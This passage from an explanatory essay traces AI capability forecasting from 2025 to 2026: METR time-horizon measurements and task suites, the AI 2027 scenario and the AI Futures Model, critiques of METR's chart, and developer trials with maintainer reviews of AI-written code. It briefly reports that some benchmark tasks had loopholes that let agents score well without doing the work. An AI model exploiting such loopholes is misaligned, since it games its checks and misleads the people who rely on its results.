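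He intuitively expected the curve to bend noticeably at horizons of weeks to months, where projects start to depend more on planning, splitting up the work and correcting mistakes. He estimated how hard each doubling would be without looking at what this implied for the formula. The estimates suggested that the formula made doublings too easy at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple.

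### How 2025 turned out

In August 2025 METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, up from 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, which meant the horizon had doubled about every four months. Measured in doublings, more than half of that growth came in the first seven weeks, with o3, which METR initially put at about an hour and a half. Between o3 and GPT-5 the doubling time was closer to six months. *AI 2027* had extrapolated the 80% horizon, forecasting a doubling time of 4.5 months. That horizon rose from 15 to 25 minutes between February and August, a doubling time of a little over seven months.

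Other observers also saw o3 as a bigger step than GPT-5. Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that most releases since GPT-4 had been incremental, with o1 and o3 as exceptions.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that time horizons doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days over the longer record. The 2025 pace was around 50% faster than the historical one, but he had thought a much larger speedup was possible because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and completing larger training runs. He had considered an eight-hour horizon by August plausible, and GPT-5 fell short of that by almost two doublings. He also thought the data were consistent with a one-time jump at o3 followed by growth near the old rate.

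Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. That gives a two-week horizon at 50% success around the start of 2028, and a one-month horizon at 80% success in about four years, when he thought AI might begin to speed up AI research substantially. He cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

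Greenblatt also disagreed with Kokotajlo about when the curve would bend. Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that superexponential growth would make horizons double twice as fast as his 170-day trend before they reached a month at 80% success, while Kokotajlo gave about 35%. Greenblatt argued that a plain exponential still fitted the data well, and that people need different skills for a project lasting several months than for one lasting a day or a week. He thought the skills stop changing much only beyond a few months, and he expected AI to reach that point at longer horizons than people do.

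AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, compared the scenario with what happened. Progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
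| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against a typical simulation reaching a superhuman coder in March 2027 | – | 1.04 times the pace |
| 80% time horizon, against the misdrawn graph | – | 0.66 times the pace |

The last two rows use the same METR results, so whether time horizons looked slow or on schedule depended on the graph that titotal had criticised. Even the better match is weak support for a 2027 date, because two paths to the same outcome can stay close together in 2025 and separate only afterwards. The April 2025 simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 typically had an 80% horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026. The project's newer model, tuned by hand to the same speed, had a horizon of about a year by then.

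The project got 65% by averaging across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The project had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 since writing the scenario, which counted against the forecast. Its later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) revised the figure to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% as a summary. That revision dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed SWE-bench score, so some of the improvement may come from grading a different set of predictions.

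Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey in which benchmarks and commercial results also diverged, relative to forecasts. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its two old methods, and its separate takeoff forecast, with a single model. The biggest improvement was a more careful treatment of how AI speeds up research. As before, the time horizon depends on effective compute and not directly on the date, so it grows more slowly if companies buy chips more slowly and faster if AI helps to improve algorithms.

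The first doubling of the horizon requires effective compute to grow by $\tau$ orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Each later doubling requires $d$ times as much growth as the one before. The total for $n$ doublings is

$$\tau\,(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{\,n-1}) = \tau\,\frac{1-d^n}{1-d}.$$

If $d$ is 1, every doubling is equally hard and horizons grow exponentially with orders of magnitude of effective compute. Lifland's median for $d$ was 0.92. At that value, going from GPT-5's 25-minute horizon to the 125 years he required for an Automated Coder takes about $10\tau$, compared with $19\tau$ if $d$ is 1, and reaching an infinite horizon takes $12.5\tau$.

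The rest of the model is a version of the feedback loop, and it determines how quickly effective compute grows. As AI improves, it automates more of the coding and gradually acquires research taste, so the company learns more from each experiment. After the Automated Coder arrives, further gains in coding matter less because the company has limited computing power for experiments. The speed of takeoff then depends mainly on research taste.

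Lifland's inputs gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo's median was 2029. He said his instincts still favoured something close to *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two, but that he had lengthened his timeline mostly because of the model.

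Kokotajlo's date would move to 2034 if he used a pure exponential and kept his other inputs, or to 2030 if horizons also doubled every four months. He preferred the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds but did not think the recent speed-up showed that the curve had begun to bend. Progress on other benchmarks had accelerated too, including some where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thought the growth of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause and expected its effect to fade.

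### Why the dates moved later

With every input at its median, the original forecast's superhuman coder arrives in December 2031 under the new model, compared with January 2027 under the superexponential version of the old method. The project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
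| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

Slower-than-expected growth in 80% horizons accounted for only about seven months of the delay. Most of it came from changes to the model itself, including the correction for diminishing returns to research.

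The projected takeoff also became slower. In the *AI 2027* forecast, once AI did all the research, each doubling of its effect on research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*. The main reason for the change was the project's estimate of how quickly AI's research taste would improve, which it based on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other skills. But the new model lets computing power keep growing during takeoff, so progress can continue even when better taste alone would not sustain it.

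Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and 60% within three. He set these odds higher than his simulations did because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Kokotajlo's median for the same interval was about one year.

In the simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when a superhuman coder arrives earlier. Among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have research taste doublings at least as fast as *AI 2027*'s, compared with 17% overall. This link is partly an assumption, because the simulations were set up so that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in research taste. Kokotajlo was unsure this was right, because a later coder would arrive when companies had far more chips, and takeoff then might be extremely fast.

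The forecast date still depends mostly on the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing $d$ alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the value of $d$. His own model leaves them out and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the project's.

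Kwa's model tracks $f$, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI does its share so quickly that only human work takes time, human labour becomes $1/(1-f)$ times as productive. He guessed that $f$ was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which makes labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. As effective compute grows, $f$ rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Raising $f$ from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

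The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032 without superexponential growth. Kwa found that pushing the date past 2036 required both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns from research, unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. The agreement with Lifland's forecast is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that a date in the early 2030s does not depend on superexponential growth. Kwa took only about 15 hours to build and write up the model, and he drew many of his inputs from other forecasters, including the AI Futures Project. The model also has no separate term for research taste, so it cannot show how quickly AI would improve once it did nearly all the research.

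## July 2025 to spring 2026: whether software tasks stand for other work

Forecasters all fit their curves to results on self-contained software tasks that a program can score. Most work, including much of AI research, is not like that. If AI is worse at other work but improves at the same rate, the forecast dates slip by a fixed amount. If it also improves more slowly, the delay grows with the number of doublings still needed. By spring 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI was worse at other work, but much weaker evidence about whether the gap was closing.

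### The checks in METR's own paper

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes, and surroundings that change while the agent works. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

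Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Each extra messy feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. If this trend held, a task with a messiness score of 12 would have a success rate about 70 points below that of an average task of the same length, so almost any agent would fail it. But the suite has no tasks that messy to test this. Kwa and colleagues also admit that they picked features they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect.

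On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves of METR's suite. This is reasonable evidence that a little messiness does not slow progress, but weak evidence about research papers, because even the messier half of the suite is fairly tidy.

Kwa and colleagues also repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from open-source projects, using six models from late 2023 to the end of 2024. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Errors in the estimates of how long the fixes take people probably explain much of the difference. Annotators had estimated the time each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code, and Kwa and colleagues counted fixes in the "under 15 minutes" group as taking about four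 minutes. Baseliners who attempted four of these took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes in the one-to-four-hour group took between two and three hours, about as expected.

If the easy fixes take longer than the annotators thought, the weaker models' horizons are too short and the SWE-bench Verified trend is too steep. On those tasks, the horizon grew 62-fold from Claude 3 Opus (50 seconds) to o1 (51 minutes). On METR's tasks, it grew sixfold, from over six minutes to 39 minutes. The replication gives no reason to think METR's trend is too fast, but it is a weak test of whether the trend carries over to other work, since both sets of tasks are software with automatic tests.

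For the last check, Kwa and colleagues used real work, five recent issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from one of METR's own programs. The program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, scored the solutions by hand. Baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81. Another issue required only short comments in ten files. It took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 93, and AI agents failed at it in all of about 30 attempts.

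The agents succeeded about as often as METR's curve predicts from the baseliners' times, and much less often than it predicts from the maintainers' times. So a two-hour horizon might represent only 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the code. A forecast of when AI could replace such people would have to add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 29 months at seven months per doubling. The check covered five issues and three models, which is too few to show whether the gap is shrinking.

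### Other domains

In July 2025 METR applied the time horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, without running new experiments. It needed an estimate of how long each benchmark's tasks take people, along with published scores for many models. The curve was the one from the original paper, plus a term $c$ for the chance of guessing correctly:

$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

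A question with four options has $c = 0.25$, and $c$ is zero when the model has to write its own answer.

Many benchmarks report only one overall percentage for each model, which is not enough to determine both the horizon $h$ and the slope $\beta$. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, at which doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and then searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. When METR tried this method on its own suite, the horizons were always within a factor of two of its original estimates and usually within 25%.

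| Kind of work | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through web pages or the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's driver-assistance software) | – | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful figure | – |

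METR's software tasks were in the middle of the leading group, so their fast growth was not unique to one suite. Computer use was about two years behind. That is consistent with a 50-fold gap, which takes 5.6 doublings to close, or just under two years at four months per doubling. At driving's slower rate of improvement, closing the same gap would have taken more than nine years.

The gap between domains can be very large. METR's January 2026 limitations note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR still thought that AI could reach horizons of days to weeks within five years, even in fields where it could then replace people only for seconds or minutes, provided those fields kept pace. Driving is the study's one example of a field that did not keep pace.

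In some domains, task length hardly predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that curve gives a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, but this does not mean the model can do 16 hours of work. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps as one about a short video. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, o1 did no worse on higher-paying jobs than on lower-paying ones, and METR does not know why.

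Much of the data is rough. Kwa, who wrote the study, estimated how long maths questions take by attempting 28 of them himself. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, he used the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews. The driving figures come from surveys and tracking apps that record when drivers take over from the software, and drivers may switch it on only where they trust it. Some public leaderboards also leave out the best models. METR treats each result as noisy and relies on the similarity across results.

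That similarity could come from how people choose benchmarks. Nearly all are cheap to run and score, and researchers may prefer to build them in fields where they expect progress soon. METR points out that the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks test almost none of the main skills of either. The study is good evidence that METR's trend holds for other easily scored intellectual tasks, but it has little bearing on work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

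### The developer trial

Between February and June 2025, METR paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects in a randomised trial. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR 2026). Developers' estimates of how much AI helped them were unreliable.

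The trial's result was hard to reconcile with the time horizon measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and many of the tasks in the trial took people about that long. An agent that could do half of them by itself should have saved the developers some time.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested one explanation, that automatic scoring misses much of what developers need. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two projects in the trial. These issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model attempted each one without seeing the tests that the human developer had written for it, and its code passed those tests 38% of the time, close to what its horizon predicts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions and found none that a maintainer could accept without further work.

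Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but none of them had adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation. METR guessed that the four would need another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. These estimates were subjective, came from people who did not maintain the projects, and covered only four submissions. Large, mature projects also have stricter standards than most software.

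Even so, METR's estimates imply that the agent should have helped. Repairing a submission would have taken 42 minutes on average, counting those that failed the tests, compared with 78 minutes to do the task from scratch. The developers in the trial were slower with AI, so either the repair estimates were too low or the time spent writing instructions, waiting for the AI and reading its code used up the savings. METR had not measured the time spent on those steps separately.

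### Would maintainers accept the code?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

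Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%, so an AI with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The approval rate averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7.

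If that gap also applied to METR's tasks, an agent would have to pass the tests 74% of the time for maintainers to accept half of its work. On METR's curve, the 50% horizon is usually five times the 80% horizon, so the tasks an agent passes 74% of the time would be about 3.4 times shorter than its 50% horizon. At seven months per doubling, agents would reach a given 50% horizon roughly a year later if success meant that maintainers accepted the work.

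The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects it was reversed. The models also improved in ways the tests do not measure. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's approval rate, but many more of its rejected changes worked and were faulted only for poor style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the style.

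Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. Automatic tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a solution that works differently. For 27 issues in METR's sample, maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests, and they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

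### Repeating the trial

METR began a second developer trial in August 2025, with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They completed over 800 tasks in 143 projects. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

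METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because AI had become too useful for people to give up. Some developers refused to join a trial that would make them do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, also could not easily say how long a task had taken.

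Most of these problems leave out the tasks and people that AI helps most, so the true time savings were probably larger than the trial measured. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as causing "material acceleration", unlike those of early 2025. The trial cannot show how large the acceleration was, but it is evidence that progress on benchmarks had carried over to at least some real work. It also suggests that usefulness to experienced developers was rising, though it had lagged behind time horizons.

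### Witkin's critique

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's chart. He emphasizes METR's own finding that no model passed more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. He thinks this should have been the headline result because those tasks are the most like real work.

Messier tasks also tend to be longer, which partly explains AI's low success rate on them. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates on messy tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points, so they reached at least 40%. Still, it is fair to say that the headline chart shows what AI can do under favourable conditions.

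Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in METR's suite to their published descriptions, and found that 11 had public solutions and 10 more had public tasks but no public solutions. If newer models knew more of the answers, growth in time horizons would look faster than it was, but Witkin does not estimate by how much. *How to game the METR plot* raises a related worry, that METR had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours and that companies knew enough about their topics to train for them.

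Most of the essay is about the human completion times. METR had about three successful attempts per task, from people it found mainly through its own staff's contacts. Witkin argues that these people earned more by working slowly, because METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour. METR also paid bonuses for success and for speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. Witkin adds that specialists in each task's subject would have been much quicker, citing the maintainers who were 5 to 18 times as fast as the baseliners.

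The argument about pay is weaker than it looks, because someone who finishes early can start another paid task and earn just as much for the next hour. Kwa and colleagues worried instead that the pay scheme made people give up too early. The small sample and the missing expertise are more serious problems.

Defenders of the chart usually reply that an error affecting every task by the same proportion would change the horizons but not the doubling time. Witkin answers that the error probably grows with task length. Specialists might save little time on a task that takes seconds and a great deal on one that takes hours, which would make true growth slower than METR reported.

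A rough calculation puts a limit on how much slower growth may have been. If METR's baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as an expert on every task of minutes or hours, and no longer than an expert on the questions that take seconds, then 2.3 to 4.2 of the nearly 12 doublings between GPT-2 and o3 would be spurious, and the real doubling time would be roughly eight and a half to ten and a half months. Starting from o3 and counting in experts' time, AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2031 and late 2034, instead of around the end of 2028. Even with this large correction, horizons would still be growing exponentially. The correction is also probably too large, because METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge, and the issues from its own program were not designed that way.

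The faster growth since 2024 took place almost entirely among longer tasks, so an error between seconds-long and hours-long tasks would explain it only if the error kept growing from tasks of minutes to tasks of hours. This can't be ruled out, because baselines for long tasks are missing.

METR did not comment before the essay came out. In its limitations note, which answers critics in general and does not name Witkin, METR concedes several of the essay's points: top engineers would be faster than the baseliners, the horizons of individual models are imprecise, and benchmarks differ from real work in many ways. It defends the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon around 2030.

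Witkin also writes that METR never calculated the uncertainty in the human times, and the confidence intervals on the chart do treat those times as fixed. But when Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random factor drawn from the spread in the real human times, their one-month forecast changed little. Random errors like these largely cancel out over many tasks, but a bias that grows with task length would not, so the test does not answer Witkin's main point.

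In the comments on Transformer, a reader argued that the chart must contain some signal, and that METR's study of other domains had already shown the trend was not limited to software. Witkin replied that people should not change their minds at all, because those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train hard for all of them. That is a good reason to give the agreement between benchmarks less weight, but not to ignore the chart, since none of these errors could plausibly produce a 3,300-fold increase by itself. Witkin accepts that AI is getting better at software engineering but denies that the chart can show how fast.

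### Tasks that a program can check

Witkin's remark about training suggests why other work might really improve more slowly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs an automatic check of each result, such as tests for code or a known answer to a maths problem. Almost every benchmark needs one too, so benchmarks mostly measure AI on the kind of task that companies can train it on directly.

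Benchmark designers cannot easily avoid overstating what AI can do in real work. METR notes that any task a program can grade can also become training material. To avoid the problem, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies use in training, which is hard for an organisation with far less money.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation. It looked at four measures of progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR's 50% horizons; an index of maths benchmarks; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier results and compared how well they predicted the next six months.

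Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The curve that did best on those three used one straight line for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and another for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. All three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

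In measurements made in 2026, horizons had doubled only about once a year for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. This suggests that much of the faster growth depends on written reasoning, which companies improve largely through reinforcement learning. The measurements cannot separate the effect of better training from that of letting models think for longer.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, although a program also scores it. It gives models five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have focused on in training. Automatic scoring may therefore not be enough for fast progress if the training differs too much from the task. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of progress hard to detect.

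If horizons double every four months on checkable tasks and every seven months on others, in line with METR's guess when it evaluated o3, the ratio between the two horizons grows about sixfold in two years. But the studies that looked for a widening gap did not clearly find one. Performance improved as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, and it is unclear whether the maintainers' approval rates rose more slowly than the test scores.

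METR suggests that a language model could judge work that no program can score, and its judgements could serve as the reward, though how well this works depends on how good the judge is. Rein told AXRP that if the methods that improved software skills are general, companies might apply them to other fields fairly easily once it was profitable. The agents in METR's review also partly succeeded at documentation and style, even though no test covered them.

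### Skills that automated AI research needs

The feedback loop in a takeoff forecast requires only the abilities of an AI company's research staff, so it does not depend on whether AI can make coffee, drive or nurse patients. Someone can therefore accept that time horizons are weak evidence about most jobs and still use them to forecast the automation of AI research. Much of that research is writing and running code, the skills that reinforcement learning has improved fastest.

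But the loop needs all, or nearly all, of the skills. METR expects the date and speed of automation to depend on how fast AI improves at whichever skills come last, and its benchmarks sample few domains where AI is far behind. If AI did all of a company's coding instantly, and coding had taken up 60% of researchers' time, each researcher would get two and a half times as much done. Much larger gains would require AI to do the rest of the job too, including deciding which questions to study. Kwa (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic merging eight times as much code does not mean it is doing eight times as much research.

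METR's tasks in this period barely tested that part of the job, because their instructions told the agent what to do. But some research judgement can be turned into a checkable task. In one RE-Bench problem, the agent has to predict the best size and training length for a language model while using less than a fiftieth of the computing power needed to train it. A program then scores the prediction. AI research may be unusually well suited to such tasks because many of its results are numbers, such as a model's error rate or training time. A company could create thousands of similar problems from its past experiments.

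That would help with choosing between experiments that give results within hours or days. It would help much less with choosing a research programme, where results are slow and expensive and nobody learns what the rejected alternatives would have produced. Doubt about whether software results carry over to other work therefore matters more for how long takeoff lasts than for when a superhuman coder arrives. The coder mainly needs skills that companies can train with automatic checks, while the later stages of takeoff depend mostly on research taste in the AI Futures Project's model.

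## January to October 2026: faster doubling and a test with too few hard tasks

A superhuman coder mainly needs the software skills that METR measures. In early 2026 METR's measurements showed faster growth but also became less precise. Between January and August, several forecasters moved their dates for automated coding one to two years earlier. In May, METR warned that its highest figures were unreliable.

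### A larger set of tasks

In late January METR replaced its original suite with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated another 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST, the METR collection that had supplied most of the first suite. Most of the tasks METR removed or updated had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work.

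The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the results for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than before, and relied on estimates for the other 26. A later METR analysis implies that about half of such estimates are wrong by a factor of two or more.

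METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it kept their old horizons when it calculated the long-run trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

Much of the change in measured growth since 2023 came from lower estimates for old models. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. Estimates for recent models rose, by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold (5.7 doublings) on the old tasks and 91-fold (6.5 doublings) on the new ones. About four fifths of the extra growth comes from GPT-4's lower estimate.

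Part of the drop came from METR moving its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. On identical tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, apparently because the old scaffold suited it better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed. METR found that the switch explained only a small part of the overall revision, but GPT-4o dates from May 2024, near the start of the shortest trend, where a low score makes later growth look faster.

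The table can also make the bend in the trend look sharper than it was. GPT-4's horizon fell on the new test, while GPT-3.5 kept its score from the older and probably more generous one, so some of the measured growth may have shifted from before 2023 to after it. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no fixed rule for choosing them. The 131-day figure is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. TH1.1 is good evidence that horizons were doubling faster than every seven months, but weaker evidence that they were doubling every three months.

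### When horizons would reach a month

Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes. Kwa and colleagues counted a working month as 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, so the horizon has to grow

$$\frac{10{,}020}{320} \approx 31.3 \text{ times}, \qquad \log_2 31.3 \approx 4.97 \text{ doublings}.$$

| Doubling time | Time needed from November 2025 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 974 days | July 2028 |
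| 131 days | 651 days | September 2027 |
| 89 days | 442 days | February 2027 |

Every row has the same starting point and target, so the 17 months between the first date and the last come entirely from which years of data a forecaster extends. The curve-fitting error METR corrected in March matters much less. It had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to a quarter, or a third of a doubling, and removing an error of that size delays the slowest date by about two months.

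Even the slowest rate gives a date about a year earlier than Kwa and colleagues' central estimate of mid-2029, because Opus 4.5 was already well above the long-run trend. TH1.1 cannot confirm any of these dates because its longest tasks take people about 30 hours, which is too short to measure a 167-hour horizon.

### Running out of hard tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

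Estimating a model's 50% horizon requires both tasks it usually solves and tasks it usually fails, and METR's suite had few that Opus 4.6 usually failed. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on biological anchors and now works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the tasks. With so few hard ones, a sample that leaves out two or three of the model's failures gives a far longer horizon.

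The two ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart. At 131 days per doubling, a forecast from the low end reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, and one from the high end reaches it in the summer of 2026. In January, simple forecasts disagreed mainly because they used different doubling times. For a forecast starting from Opus 4.6, uncertainty about the starting horizon matters about as much as the choice of doubling time.

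A few tasks could also change the central estimate a lot. About 15% of the suite was public, including all five of its RE-Bench machine learning problems. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of them every time, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it. On three others, the success rate rose from 25% or 50% with Opus 4.5 to at least 86% with Opus 4.6.

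That pattern would fit a model that had seen the answers. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and the model is also unusually good at other problems where the goal is to improve a measurable score, as it is here. METR suspects the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

Noise in the human times, which tends to exaggerate the longest ones, probably raised the figure too. METR could not remove the noise, so it estimated the effect by adding more. It multiplied the task lengths by random factors of increasing size, refitted the curve 200 times at each noise level, and recorded how the horizon rose. Extrapolating back to zero noise suggested that correcting for it would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer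 than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe Mythos as the last model on the chart. At that point METR had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, which had already been released, and it did not have a harder task suite until TH2 in November.

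Longer tasks are expensive to build. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post, estimates that collecting even the incomplete human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length. About half of METR's baseline attempts on its longer tasks failed, so getting three successful times for a 40-hour task would take around six attempts, or up to 240 hours of skilled work. At the $50 to $100 an hour METR paid, 240 hours would cost $12,000 to $24,000, not including writing the task or checking its scoring. The commenter adds that longer tasks are also less realistic, because most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not self-contained.

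### Ten times longer is not always the same step

Nguyen and Fithian's October paper asks whether equal distances on METR's chart represent equal amounts of progress. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t),$$

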